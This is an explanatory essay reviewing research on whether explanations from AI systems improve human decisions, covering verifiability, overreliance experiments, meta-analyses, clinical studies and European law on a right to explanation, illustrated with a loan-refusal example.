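Here *a* is the action, *s* is the state and *u* is the utility. The value of the signal is *R*(*V*) − *R*(∅). Nobody with only that signal can do better on average than the ideal agent, so *R*(*V*) is also an upper limit on what people can achieve on average.

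Guo and colleagues use these scores to define three values:

| Value | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅) | The most anyone could gain by using the facts of each case perfectly |
| Human-complementary | *R*(*X*) − *R*(*H*) | How much of the useful information is missing from people's decisions without the explanation |
| Behavioural | *B*(with) − *B*(without) | How much the explanation changes the results people really get |

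*X* stands for the facts of the case, *H* for the decisions people make without the explanation, and *B* for the average utility they achieve. The behavioural value can be negative, because an explanation can lead people to make worse decisions.

### Why an ideal agent gains nothing

Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal agent has no use for an explanation *Z* that software computes from the facts *X* and the model's prediction *Ŷ*, so *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*). The theoretical value is therefore the same for every such explanation of a given task.

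This is because anyone who has the facts and the prediction could, in principle, compute the explanation too. Suppose the officer learns that the refused applicant lost 3 points for a low income and 3 for missed payments. Every applicant with the same four facts gets the same attribution, whether they would have repaid or defaulted, so it can't help the officer tell them apart. The proof rests on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal can't make it more useful for any decision. By the same argument, the prediction is redundant for an ideal agent who has all the model's inputs.

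Real loan officers don't know how often each combination of facts leads to default, so an explanation can still help them. Guo and colleagues describe people who take in the facts imperfectly. An explanation may make the important facts easier for them to use. Others understand the facts but choose badly, perhaps because they are short of time. They may be able to check a prediction by comparing the model's reasons with their own. Someone who knows nothing about lending can't make that comparison and needs direct information, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

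Their medical example concerns a doctor deciding whether to perform a biopsy. Doing the biopsy has a utility of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while skipping it has a utility of 0.5. A biopsy is therefore worthwhile only when the disease is more than 50% likely, and a doctor who never does one is sure of 0.5. Using hospital records that included chest X-rays, the researchers estimated that perfect use of the facts would add about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the baseline, so there is room for an explanation to help.

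They then compared LIME, SHAP and two kinds of example: the most similar patient with the same prediction and the most similar patient with a different prediction. For an agent who saw only the explanation, the examples were more informative than LIME or SHAP. But each explanation by itself was worth much less than 0.12, so a doctor would still have to get most of the information from the X-ray.

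The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, but it is poor evidence of what doctors miss because no doctors took part. The researchers simulated doctors' decisions by applying a rule to radiology reports, and they inferred the disease, a heart condition, from blood tests. The value therefore shows only that the simulated decisions contained almost none of the useful information.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed experiments with people. In one, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that mattered most to a model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. The confidence intervals overlap, so much of the benefit may have come from something other than the explanation's content, such as closer reading.

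The proposition doesn't apply when an explanation gives the person new information. A chatbot may cite a document its user has never seen, or a credit system may reveal an input that is missing from the officer's file. It also doesn't apply when people see a simplified version of the data and the software bases its explanation on the full version.

People may also know something the data leaves out, for example that the missed payments were a bank's clerical error. The ceiling calculated from the data would then be too low. Guo and colleagues suggest testing for this by giving the ideal agent people's decisions as well as the recorded facts. If the score rises, people are using information that isn't in the records.

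### Explanations that let people check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help with decisions only to the extent that they make it easy for a person to check whether an output is correct. Their standard is complementary performance, where a person and a system together do better than either would alone.

Suppose a system reports that a maze has a solution. Without an explanation, a person must either solve the maze or trust the system's answer. If the system draws the path, the person can trace it and check whether it crosses a wall.

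Fok and Weld compare the path to what computer scientists call a certificate, which makes an answer quick to check even when it was slow to find. For example, colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour may take an enormous search, but anyone who has a colouring can check it by looking at each link once.

Such checks have limits. If the path crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have another way through. The right explanation also depends on the question. If a person wants to know which of three exits is closest, a path to only one of them doesn't help much. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would be enough, though the person would still have to trust that no shorter paths exist.

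Explanations in the same format can let people check one answer but not another. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm it. Highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to confirm that the review is positive, because the rest of it may be scathing. A valid path through a maze shows that the maze can be solved, even if the path doesn't reflect how the AI reached its answer, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it did the sum.

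Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that the explanation made verification possible in five of them, the only five in which explanations clearly led to complementary performance. But they classified the explanations after the results were known, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

### What catching mistakes is worth

Suppose a system is right in 80 cases out of 100. A person accepts its output unless they notice a mistake, in which case they work out the answer themselves and get it right 60% of the time. The result depends on how many of the 20 mistakes they notice:

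| Mistakes noticed | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| All 20 | 80 + (20 × 0.6) = 92 |
| 10 | 80 + (10 × 0.6) = 86 |
| None, because the person always follows the system | 80 |

In general, a person's accuracy with an AI system's help is *p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *h*, where *p* is the system's accuracy, *c* is the share of its mistakes that the person notices, and *h* is how often the person then finds the right answer. With perfect checking, even a bad system can help. Fok and Weld imagine one that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 82% with its help, and someone right 50% of the time would reach 55%. These gains may be too small to justify the time spent checking.

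These sums hold only if the person never rejects a correct output. Suppose they notice half of the mistakes but also reject a quarter of the 80 correct outputs, and again get 60% of the rejected cases right by themselves. They turn 8 correct decisions into wrong ones, and the total falls from 86 to 78, below the 80 they would get by always following the system. An explanation that looks strange when the output is right can cause these false alarms. They do more harm when a system is usually right, because there are more correct outputs to reject.

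For a yes-or-no decision, anyone who knows the output is wrong also knows the right answer. Noticing half of the mistakes would then bring the total number of correct answers to 90, provided the person didn't reject any correct outputs.

### When people bother to check

People may decide that checking an AI system's output isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort and benefits of checking against those of simply following the system. On this account, over-reliance is partly a choice, and an explanation reduces it by making checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

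Suppose one output in five is wrong, a check always reveals and corrects the mistake, and each correction is worth $50. The check is then worth $10 on average, so it makes sense only if it takes less than $10 worth of effort. If only one output in a hundred were wrong, the same check would be worth 50 cents. People may therefore have good reason to check a very reliable system less, even though its remaining mistakes will then go unnoticed.

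Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the suggested path highlighted on the maze, and this path crossed a wall when the suggestion was wrong. On the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, the highlighted path reduced over-reliance, but it made no clear difference on mazes 10 or 25 squares wide.

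Written directions, such as "left, up, right", were no better than no explanation, presumably because following them across the maze was hard work. When the researchers changed the colour of the path after it crossed a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. People also followed wrong suggestions less when they earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze.

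The theory had predicted that highlighting would help on the medium mazes too. The researchers suggest that those mazes weren't hard enough, and they attribute some earlier failures of explanations to tasks that were too easy or explanations that were too complicated. Such reasons are easy to find afterwards, so a stricter test would measure the effort of checking before predicting the result.

Their last study partly addressed this by measuring how much pay people would give up for an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for highlighted paths on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for highlighted paths than for written directions. But highlighted paths hadn't clearly reduced over-reliance on medium mazes compared with no explanation, so people may want an explanation for reasons other than catching mistakes.

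The mazes also made checking unusually easy, because a mistake always showed up as a line through a wall. SHAP values have no comparable visible sign of a mistake.

### Verification without understanding

An output can be fully verified before anyone understands it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who work on the language and its main mathematics library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

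Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two programs confirmed that it proved the library's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and several proof checkers, some written independently, accepted the proof. People still had to make sure that the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, because even a perfect check of the wrong statement would have been useless. Experts had examined the library's statement carefully.

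Torres (2026) points out in *No. 035*, a newsletter on AI and science, that none of this explains why the hypothesis is true. The newsletter also reports that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes further computer checks, all of which the proof passed, and a 265-page guide for human readers. The 22 November version of the guide was unfinished and relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove outright.

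De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians have traditionally expected a proof to convey ideas they can grasp and share. They add that proofs have a special status because a reader can in principle check them without trusting anyone else. "Empty" is too strong, since mathematicians can now use the result in other work without fear that it is false. But someone who wants to know why the primes behave this way will need a different explanation.

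### Decisions nobody can check

Loan decisions have no such certificate, since checking the file and the points shows only that the lender applied its model correctly. Fok and Weld accept that many decisions are like this. They borrow a distinction from research on human groups between mathematical problems and matters of judgement. One person with the right answer to a mathematical problem can often convince the rest of the group by demonstrating it. Fok and Weld classify loan applications as matters of judgement, which may have no demonstrable answer.

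An explanation can still reveal a serious fault. If a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think such clear signs are rare, because systems often make mistakes for plausible reasons. A system may also be right despite a bad explanation, so the doctor still has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

Uncertain outcomes also cause problems for the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is following the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose two applicants have identical files and the model predicts that both will repay, but one defaults. By that definition, the officer should have followed the prediction for one applicant and rejected it for the other, although the officer had no way to tell them apart.

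Fok and Weld would instead judge the officer's strategy. They think people should follow a system when what they know at the time gives them reason to expect it to do better than they would. Experienced photographers, for example, use automatic exposure for most pictures but override it in snow. Judging strategy is fairer for lending, and it gives explanations a use besides verification. A note that the model does badly on self-employed applicants would help the officer see when to rely more on their own judgement, even though it would not verify any single score.

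Guo and colleagues also argue, against Fok and Weld, that information about a model's reliability can help people make better use of what they already know. They are right that an explanation can improve decisions without verifying anything. But the two sides disagree partly because they use different standards. Highlighting words in hotel reviews made people more accurate than they were without highlighting, so it had behavioural value. Fok and Weld count the same experiment as a failure because people working with the model did not outperform both people alone and the model alone.

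### Uses beyond a single decision

Fok and Weld's argument covers only people deciding individual cases with a system's advice. An explanation that doesn't improve those decisions may still help people find faults in a model or learn a skill. In the chess study, for example, useful explanations helped people solve later puzzles without the assistant. A test that recorded only whether people accepted each suggested move would have missed this benefit.

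The value-of-information framework can cover such uses if researchers define the decision differently. Guo and colleagues set up an audit to judge whether a language model had been trained on toxic comments. A second language model, standing in for a human auditor, became 4 percentage points more accurate when it saw descriptions of five features active inside the first model. Two models can produce the same text while differing internally, so the explanation may contain information that the input and output don't, and could therefore help even an ideal auditor.

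The refused applicant also has to decide whether to dispute the refusal. They know their payment history but may not know what the lender has on file. A letter that cites missed payments gives them something to check, and if they paid on time, their bank statements may prove it. But the letter also has to mention the low income, or the applicant can't tell whether winning the dispute would get them the loan.

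## Do people decide better when they are given explanations?

In experiments, people usually decide better with an AI system's help than without it, but adding an explanation to the system's answer improves their decisions little on average. An explanation can in principle improve a decision, most clearly when it lets someone check the answer.

### The pooled results

The most direct evidence comes from a meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), which pools results from 27 articles about tasks with right and wrong answers. Some experiments compared people who had an AI system's prediction and an explanation with people who had no help. Others compared them with people who had only the prediction.

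The tasks differed, so Haag expressed each result in standard deviations:

effect = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose loan officers judge 70% of their files correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An effect of 0.5 standard deviations would raise their average to 75%.

| Comparison | Participants | Effect (95% confidence interval) | Gain for these officers |
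|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and explanation, against no help | about 4,600 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 5.2 points |
| Prediction and explanation, against prediction only | about 7,700 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.9 points |

Most of the benefit of explained AI advice seems to come from the prediction rather than the explanation. A study that compares explained advice only with no advice can therefore make explanations look far more useful than they are.

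Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which depends partly on how the researchers assigned people to groups and whether they published a plan beforehand. Explanations added 0.28 in the four high-risk studies, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns, and 0.05 in the low-risk ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is narrowly short of statistical significance.

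No type of explanation is clearly better than the others. Compared with the prediction alone, feature attributions added 0.11, examples added 0.07 and counterfactuals subtracted 0.02. Only the figure for attributions is statistically significant by itself, and the differences among the three could be due to chance. Haag suggests that the fit between the explanation and the task matters more than the type, though the data don't test this.

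In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked more broadly at how well people perform with AI. They collected 370 results from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

Whether an experiment included explanations made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because it mostly compares experiments that also differed in other ways. The result did depend on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone.

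Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI alone 73%, and people using the AI 69%. In classifying bird photographs, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI alone 73%, and people using the AI 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, explanations may help least on the tasks people do poorly on their own, where they most need help.

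Most of those systems did not generate text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was similar. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35.

This time, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But the comparison is with people who had no AI at all, so the explanations may not have caused the larger gain. The systems that gave explanations may have given better answers, or been used on tasks where AI helps more. The researchers also tested many such patterns without correcting for the number of tests, and they call the results exploratory.

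### Following right and wrong advice alike

The average effect is small partly because explanations often make people follow an AI system more, whether or not it is right. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies could easily hide this because the AI was much more accurate than the people using it, so anything that made people agree with it raised their scores.

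Suppose a person makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with a model's advice. At first they follow 80% of the advice, and after seeing explanations they follow 90%. In both cases they follow right and wrong advice equally often. Their correct decisions are the right advice they follow plus the wrong advice they reject:

| Model's accuracy | Follows 80% of advice | Follows 90% of advice |
|---|---|---|
| 80 right out of 100 | 64 + 4 = 68 | 72 + 2 = 74 |
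| 50 right out of 100 | 40 + 10 = 50 | 45 + 5 = 50 |

With the better model, the person makes six more correct decisions but catches only half as many of the model's mistakes. If a study reported only accuracy, the explanations would appear to have helped. The person would have done even better by always following the model, with 80 correct decisions.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They asked 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words (for the reviews) or a written argument (for the logic questions).

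People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone in every version of the experiment. But showing people explanations didn't help more than showing them the AI's confidence. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

The researchers tried to fix this by also highlighting the evidence for the other answer. In a pilot study with beer reviews, this seemed to reduce over-reliance, perhaps because people could no longer stop reading at the first highlighted sentence. But people who saw only the evidence for the AI's answer were more accurate overall. In the main study, the researchers showed the evidence for the other answer only when the AI was unsure, which didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

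Written explanations from language models seem to have a similar effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people GPT-4o's predictions about whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the rest also read an explanation the model wrote in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Everyone made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

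The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the model's predictions significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, while the increase with persuasive explanations was not quite significant. The extremely persuasive style had less effect on how often people followed the model, possibly because it was less convincing, but it slowed them down considerably.

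The model was right roughly 70% of the time, so following it more often might have raised accuracy. At that rate, accuracy stays level only if people's acceptance of wrong advice rises more than twice as much, in percentage points, as their acceptance of right advice. Marusich and colleagues found that much of the increase in acceptance came when the model was wrong. They hadn't planned that analysis, and the experiment may have missed a small change in accuracy, so the exact split between right and wrong advice is uncertain.

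Explanations showed no clear benefit for loan decisions either. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, asked 288 people to approve or refuse eight loan requests each. One group had no AI, another saw only the AI's prediction and information about its reliability, and four groups also saw an explanation in the form of similar past cases, feature attributions, rules or counterfactuals.

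In Cau and Spano's planned analysis, the effect of counterfactuals on accuracy missed the significance threshold they had set, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups in direct comparisons. They nevertheless conclude that counterfactuals improved accuracy. An unplanned analysis gave more support for this, so the idea is worth testing again. People also rated counterfactuals harder to understand than feature attributions.

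The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect. When it was high, the odds that people followed the prediction were more than three times as great. Stated confidence is useful only if it is accurate. Participants read that the AI was right 83% of the time, but it was right on only 63% of the cases they saw.

### Evidence people can use

Some explanations seem to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players in two tournaments. For part of each match, a team agreed on its own answer. The team then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and gave a final answer.

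The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. Picking one of the two AI answers at random would have scored 59.4%, and picking the right one whenever either AI had it would have scored 77.6%. The teams therefore got some questions right that both AIs got wrong.

Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one case, one of two AIs agreed with the team's answer and reported 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The less confident AI's explanation cited the text of the question, so the players switched to its answer, which was correct.

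This result is promising, but Gor and colleagues did not vary the explanations experimentally, and the systems that cited clues may also have been better, or the questions easier. Every AI answer came with an explanation, so the study can't show how the teams would have done without any. When an observer noted why teams revised their answers, the observer attributed only 4.4% of cases to explanations and 54.8% to agreement between AI answers.

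Players also responded to some features that were poor guides to quality. The best signs that an AI answer was correct were coherent reasoning and an explanation that showed an understanding of the question. Players' choices followed more superficial features, such as quotation marks and words that matched the question. Only one feature, the use of evidence from the question, was among both the six best predictors of correctness and the six best predictors of players' choices. If developers learned that quotations win people over, they could add them to bad explanations too.

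How an explanation looks can also affect whether people find its mistakes. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 university students to check solutions to school maths problems. Each student checked ten solutions and had to name the wrong step in any they rejected. One group read ordinary text. The other three used displays that put the problem beside the solution, gave each quantity its own colour, and had buttons for moving through the steps:

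| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong steps identified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Text in separate steps | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Lines of simplified computer code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram linking the quantities | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Nine of every ten solutions contained a planted mistake, so a student who rejected all of them without reading would have scored 90% in the first column, more than any group. The second column is better evidence, because guessing wouldn't have revealed which step was wrong. On that measure, students using each interactive display did significantly better than those given ordinary text.

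Each student saw only one correct solution, so the study provides little evidence about false alarms. A display that made students suspicious of everything would have done well. Zhou and colleagues also report identical test statistics for accuracy, finding the wrong step, and response time, which is almost certainly a copying mistake. The separate comparisons between displays are more believable, but the figures need checking before anyone relies on their precise size.

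A lender could use the same idea to show an officer where each fact in a file came from. That would help the officer find a wrongly recorded missed payment, but not predict whether the borrower will default.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

An explanation that contains good evidence doesn't help people who don't read it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of how competent the system is, which the mere presence of explanations can improve.

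The researchers therefore tested cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a quick decision so that the person has to think. In an online experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by estimating how much they would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar they would taste.

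Two groups saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, one of them with a warning when the AI was unsure. Three other groups used forcing designs:

- People made their own choice first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their mind.
- People waited 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

Taken together, the forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with the two ordinary ones, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone. The explanations were the same as in the ordinary design, so the improvement came from when and how people saw them.

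People gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, finding them harder to use and liking and trusting them less. People who enjoy demanding mental work also benefited more, so these designs may widen the gap between careful and less careful users.

Other evidence supports asking people for their own judgement first. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made better decisions if they saw the AI's advice only after deciding for themselves. In the apartment-price study described above, people who could see the model's formula corrected more of its mistakes when they had first made their own estimate.

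But Cau and Spano cite several later studies warning that such gains may only reflect more agreement with the AI. An officer who is right 60% of the time alone would become more accurate by simply adopting the answers of a model that is right 80% of the time, without ever questioning it. Researchers have to separately examine cases where the advice is wrong, as Buçinca and colleagues did, to find out whether people are thinking harder.

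Committing to an answer can also make people reluctant to give it up. The quiz teams always answered first. When their answer was wrong and one AI agreed with it, they failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Strong teams were especially prone to this. A loan officer who has already decided to refuse might treat a low score as confirmation and never read the reasons.

A 30-second wait on each of forty files also adds twenty minutes to an officer's day. A lender could use the forcing step only for scores near the threshold, but it would then miss the cases where the model is confident and wrong.

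### Doctors and other clinicians

Medical studies test people who know their subject and have good reason to care about mistakes. Their expertise might help them notice when an explanation makes no medical sense.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) found that explanations did not reliably improve clinicians' decisions. In this randomised study, 457 hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and judged the likely causes. Some of the AI predictions were deliberately biased, for example by giving too much weight to a patient's age, and these lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with no AI. When the clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model, their accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than with no AI, and the difference between the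 two figures was not significant. The explanations highlighted areas that had little to do with the disease, which should have revealed the bias.

Studies that use only correct advice can't show whether explanations make people more likely to accept wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was right, so anything that made clinicians more likely to agree would have raised their accuracy. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend testing how explanations affect people when the AI is wrong.

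Explanations may help clinicians more when they work outside their speciality. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which 223 doctors read X-rays with advice. For some, marks on the image showed what the advice referred to. The marks improved diagnosis among doctors in internal and emergency medicine (P = 0.042) but not significantly among radiologists (P = 0.12). A significant result in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ, though a difference would make sense because radiologists would already know where to look.

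*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes another study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when a map also showed which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The increase from adding the map was not significant. The neurosurgeons all went through the conditions in the same order, so practice could have contributed to the gains.

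Two studies of melanoma used explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's own reasoning. The first, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), involved 116 clinicians. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* reports that the explanations increased the clinicians' trust in the system and their confidence, but these increases do not show that their diagnoses improved.

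The second, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), did find an improvement. It asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images and tracked their eye movements. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with an ordinary AI system. In a set with equal numbers of each, that is about one more correct diagnosis per 36 images. The gain could be worthwhile for a dangerous cancer, but it is small enough that the study should be repeated. Dermatologists looked longer at difficult images and at those where they disagreed with the AI, which suggests that they weren't simply accepting its answers.

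Explanations don't consistently raise clinicians' trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues found ten studies that measured it. Explanations raised trust in five, could raise or lower it in two, and had no clear effect in three. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias, and none assessed how much trust would have been appropriate.

One of those studies, by Naiseh and colleagues, also looked at how 41 doctors and pharmacists made decisions about chemotherapy. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them identify wrong recommendations. They tended to skip long or repetitive explanations, and some said they would be reluctant to use the tool because it took so much mental effort.

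### From a short experiment to daily work

In short experiments, researchers know the right answers, decide when the AI makes a mistake, and choose at random who sees an explanation. This lets them separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction, which is hard to do in a bank or a hospital. When explanations repeatedly fail to help people reject wrong advice in these experiments, a lender has no reason to assume that explanations will protect its applicants.

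But experiments can include far more wrong advice than people would get in practice. Nine of every ten solutions shown to the maths students contained mistakes, and about three of every eight files shown to the loan participants had wrong predictions. A display that helps people find mistakes when they expect to see some might be of little help to an officer whose system is wrong in one of every fifty files.

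People at work also have time to learn how a system behaves, which an experiment with eight loan files doesn't allow. Over the quiz tournament, teams improved from 27.1% to 75.0% at choosing the right answer when the AI systems disagreed. But the players quickly saw how well each system was doing. Loan officers mostly lack that feedback, and without it, more experience could just as easily lead to habit as to better judgement.

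The participants differ too. Those in the loan experiment rated their experience with such decisions at 1.8 out of 5 on average. In *AutoAnalysis*, people recruited through online work platforms gained less from AI than other participants did. Professionals may benefit more from an explanation because they know more. They may also benefit less because they are too busy to read it, as the chemotherapy study suggests.

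Most experiments also measure only accuracy on the current task, so they miss the kind of learning seen in the chess study. Haag had to leave out studies that showed people an explanation after one decision to help them with the next. This evidence would also miss the benefit of an explanation that helped a colleague review the decision later.

Research in working clinics has only partly filled these gaps. The melanoma study at several German centres found that an AI system had better balanced accuracy than the dermatologists, but the study did not examine explanations or how the system would change the dermatologists' treatment decisions.

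A lender could run a more realistic test by giving explanations to a random half of its officers for a year. It would soon know how often each group overruled the score, and eventually how many of each group's borrowers defaulted, but not whether the refused applicants would have repaid. To find out whether explanations help officers catch unjustified refusals, the lender would have to approve a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse, and accept the losses.

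## What must people be told about a decision made about them?

A lender may owe a refused applicant an explanation whether or not explanations improve anyone's decisions. European and American law both give applicants a right to reasons. EU law requires reasons that enable the applicant to challenge the decision, while US law mainly requires the lender to name the factors that counted most.

### The European right to an explanation

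The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. The person affected can generally give their side, contest the result, and ask for a human to intervene. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this phrase created a right to an explanation, and in 2017 Wachter and colleagues wrote that the GDPR contained no such legally binding right.

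The Court of Justice of the European Union settled this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a phone contract that cost €10 a month. A mobile operator had turned down a customer because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that, according to a court in Vienna, showed very good credit standing. Another Austrian court had ruled in 2019 that the agency broke the GDPR, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment because it thought the agency had already told her enough.

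CK went to court to have the judgment enforced, and the Vienna court had to work out what the agency should disclose. The court's expert proposed disclosing CK's data, the formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check all this.

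The EU court didn't adopt that list. It held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation", which must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Companies can't use a system's complexity as an excuse for not explaining it. The lender's four-line points table would probably pass this test because most people could follow it, but a printout of a neural network would fail.

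The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, because a plausible account of some other calculation wouldn't satisfy them. If the score CK received differed from the one that lost her the contract, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the difference.

The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell someone to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. It left that judgement to the Vienna court, so companies may use this form of explanation but don't have to. The lender's letter could do this by giving the counterfactual that names both the income and the missed payments.

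Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it could withhold further details to protect trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that wants to withhold information to protect trade secrets or other people's personal data must give that information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. CK may still never see the formula herself and would then have to rely on a judge who has examined it.

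An earlier ruling, known as SCHUFA, determines who owes the explanation when one company calculates a score and another uses it. The law firm Arthur Cox's guide, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, explains that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it. A credit agency therefore owes an explanation even when a phone company that relies heavily on its score makes the final choice. The rule probably wouldn't cover a lender whose officers decide for themselves and give the score little weight.

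### Newer European rules

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, covers some decisions that the GDPR misses. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so a lender can't avoid the requirement by having an officer sign the refusal.

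It is unclear whether this right applies yet. According to the current timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions, none of which mentions Article 86. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk. Read literally, Article 86 already applies. A lender could reply that nobody can have a right concerning high-risk systems before the rules that make a system high-risk take effect. The amending law doesn't settle which reading is right.

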